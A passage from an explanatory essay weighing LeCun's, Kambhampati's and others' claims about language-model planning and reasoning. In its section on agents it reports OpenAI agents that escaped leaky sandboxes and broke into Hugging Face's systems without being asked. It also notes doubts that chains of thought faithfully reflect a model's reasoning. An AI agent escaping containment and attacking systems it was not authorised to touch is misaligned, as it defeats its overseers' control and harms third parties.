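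Kambhampati's group now describes reasoning models as "better generators", which guess correctly more often than older models but still belong in a loop with a checker. The group's own experiment supports this, since o1 became more accurate inside LLM-Modulo, their version of that loop. The case for a checker is strongest where errors have serious consequences, and it no longer depends on the models being unable to plan.

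### LeCun: the argument moves to the physical world

LeCun has conceded much about language models' ability with text but very little about their intelligence. His 2023 slides listed mathematics among the things they were "not good for". In July 2026, he told a conference in Paris that they handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul that October, he granted that they are strong at coding and mathematics but said they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

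He has also raised the standard that he says the models cannot meet. He told an audience in Las Vegas in January 2025 that there was "absolutely no way" autoregressive language models of the current type would reach human intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. A year later he called them a dead end "when it comes to superintelligence", in an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. A system could plan very well and still fall short of either standard, so these claims are compatible with nearly all the results on planning.

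In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, LeCun repeated his older point that nobody can assign a probability to every possible next frame of a video, The Decoder reported. Brown replied that simple rules can produce complex abilities at scale, as evolution did, and that current models solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. His reply is good evidence about mathematics but does not address LeCun's point about video.

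LeCun's argument counts against predicting every pixel, but less clearly against predicting a description, such as a language model's statement that a tilted glass will spill. LeCun's own JEPA design also predicts a description, but it learns that description from video, whereas words may be too coarse to tell a robot how hard to grip the glass. That weakness is plausible, and household robots would be the place to look for it. LeCun said in January 2025 that world models could bring robotics its ChatGPT moment in three to five years.

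LeCun has revised his comparison between text and sight in a way that weakens it. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, he now gives the optic nerves 2 million bytes per second, a tenth of his old figure, and the model 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each. Both totals come to about 10^14 bytes, so the child no longer has the advantage in quantity. LeCun can still argue that the child learns far more about the physical world from the same amount of data, but that is an argument about the kind of data and the method of learning. He concluded in the interview that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI. Even if that is true, it does not apply to the many commercial models that also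 train on images.

Another of his recent statements is harder to reconcile with the evidence. *지미 리 “소버린 AI 핵심은 ‘모델’ 아닌 ‘운영’* (곽, 2026), a Korean newspaper report on the Seoul event, reports that he said today's AI mostly combines and repeats what people already know. The solution to the unit distance problem was new, even if the model found it by combining known techniques.

LeCun's remarks about agents have shifted in a similar way. In January 2025 he said that nobody knew how to build agentic systems. In October 2026 Forlini asked him about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that July (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them.

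He was making a point about safety, but it also counts against his older claim. Agents that pursue an assigned goal for three days, escape their containment and break into another company's systems are planning in the practical sense, even if badly. The remark also goes too far, since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, a commentary that shares his view that the agents served goals people had set, notes that a minority of them refused to take part. LeCun might reply that computer systems, like text, are made of symbols, so an agent can predict the effects of its actions there much more easily than in a kitchen. That would be consistent with his current position, but it would concede the original dispute as far as digital settings are concerned.

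### The forecast for March 2028

LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models, and about sixteen months of that period remain. The most developed alternative for text is the diffusion language model, which can change an early word after writing a later one. The runner-up in the 2025 ARC contest used one, but a contest on small puzzles under a tight budget is little evidence about what people use for everyday work.

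Coding agents are in wide use, and in published language model designs, such as DeepSeek's, the model still writes one token at a time. This is evidence against the claim that autoregressive models cannot act autonomously. Outsiders cannot inspect the closed models, so one of them could in principle already work differently.

LeCun's own company is unlikely to make the forecast come true. He told Fortune that its world models are AI for the physical world and not about language, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). He expects them to become central to AI and gradually displace language models from their dominant role. Even if that happens, a better model for robots would give programmers and lawyers no reason to stop using language models.

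The forecast therefore looks likely to fail, at least as he worded it in 2023. The version he gave at Davos, in which autoregressive models survive but not as the central component, will be harder to judge. An agent already consists of a model, a harness, tools and sometimes a checker, and people could disagree about which is central. One way to decide would be to replace each part with an older version and see which replacement reduces performance the most.

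### Who gains from each answer

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and became executive chair of AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round to build world models. His investors gain if people believe language models are a dead end. But he was making the same argument in 2022, when he worked at Meta, which developed language models, and he says some people there would have liked him to stop. Chollet has started a company that combines deep learning with program synthesis, the approach he recommended over language models. Kambhampati has less at stake commercially. His group's 2025 paper lists grants from two American defense research agencies and a gift from the chip company Qualcomm.

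The companies on the other side have much more to gain. OpenAI and DeepSeek both advertise their reasoning models with benchmark scores. LeCun has described how such scores can mislead, telling the Financial Times that the results for Meta's Llama 4 were "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests.

Statements people make against their own interest deserve more weight. One is LeCun's admission that language models are good at code and mathematics. Another comes from Pavel Izmailov, who works for both Anthropic and New York University and helped build Anthropic's first reasoning model. He told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning even encourages a model to write a chain of thought that reflects how it reached its answer.

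Bubeck's account of the unit distance proof serves his employer's interest and is difficult to check. He said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could "just go and look at it", but the company had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model.
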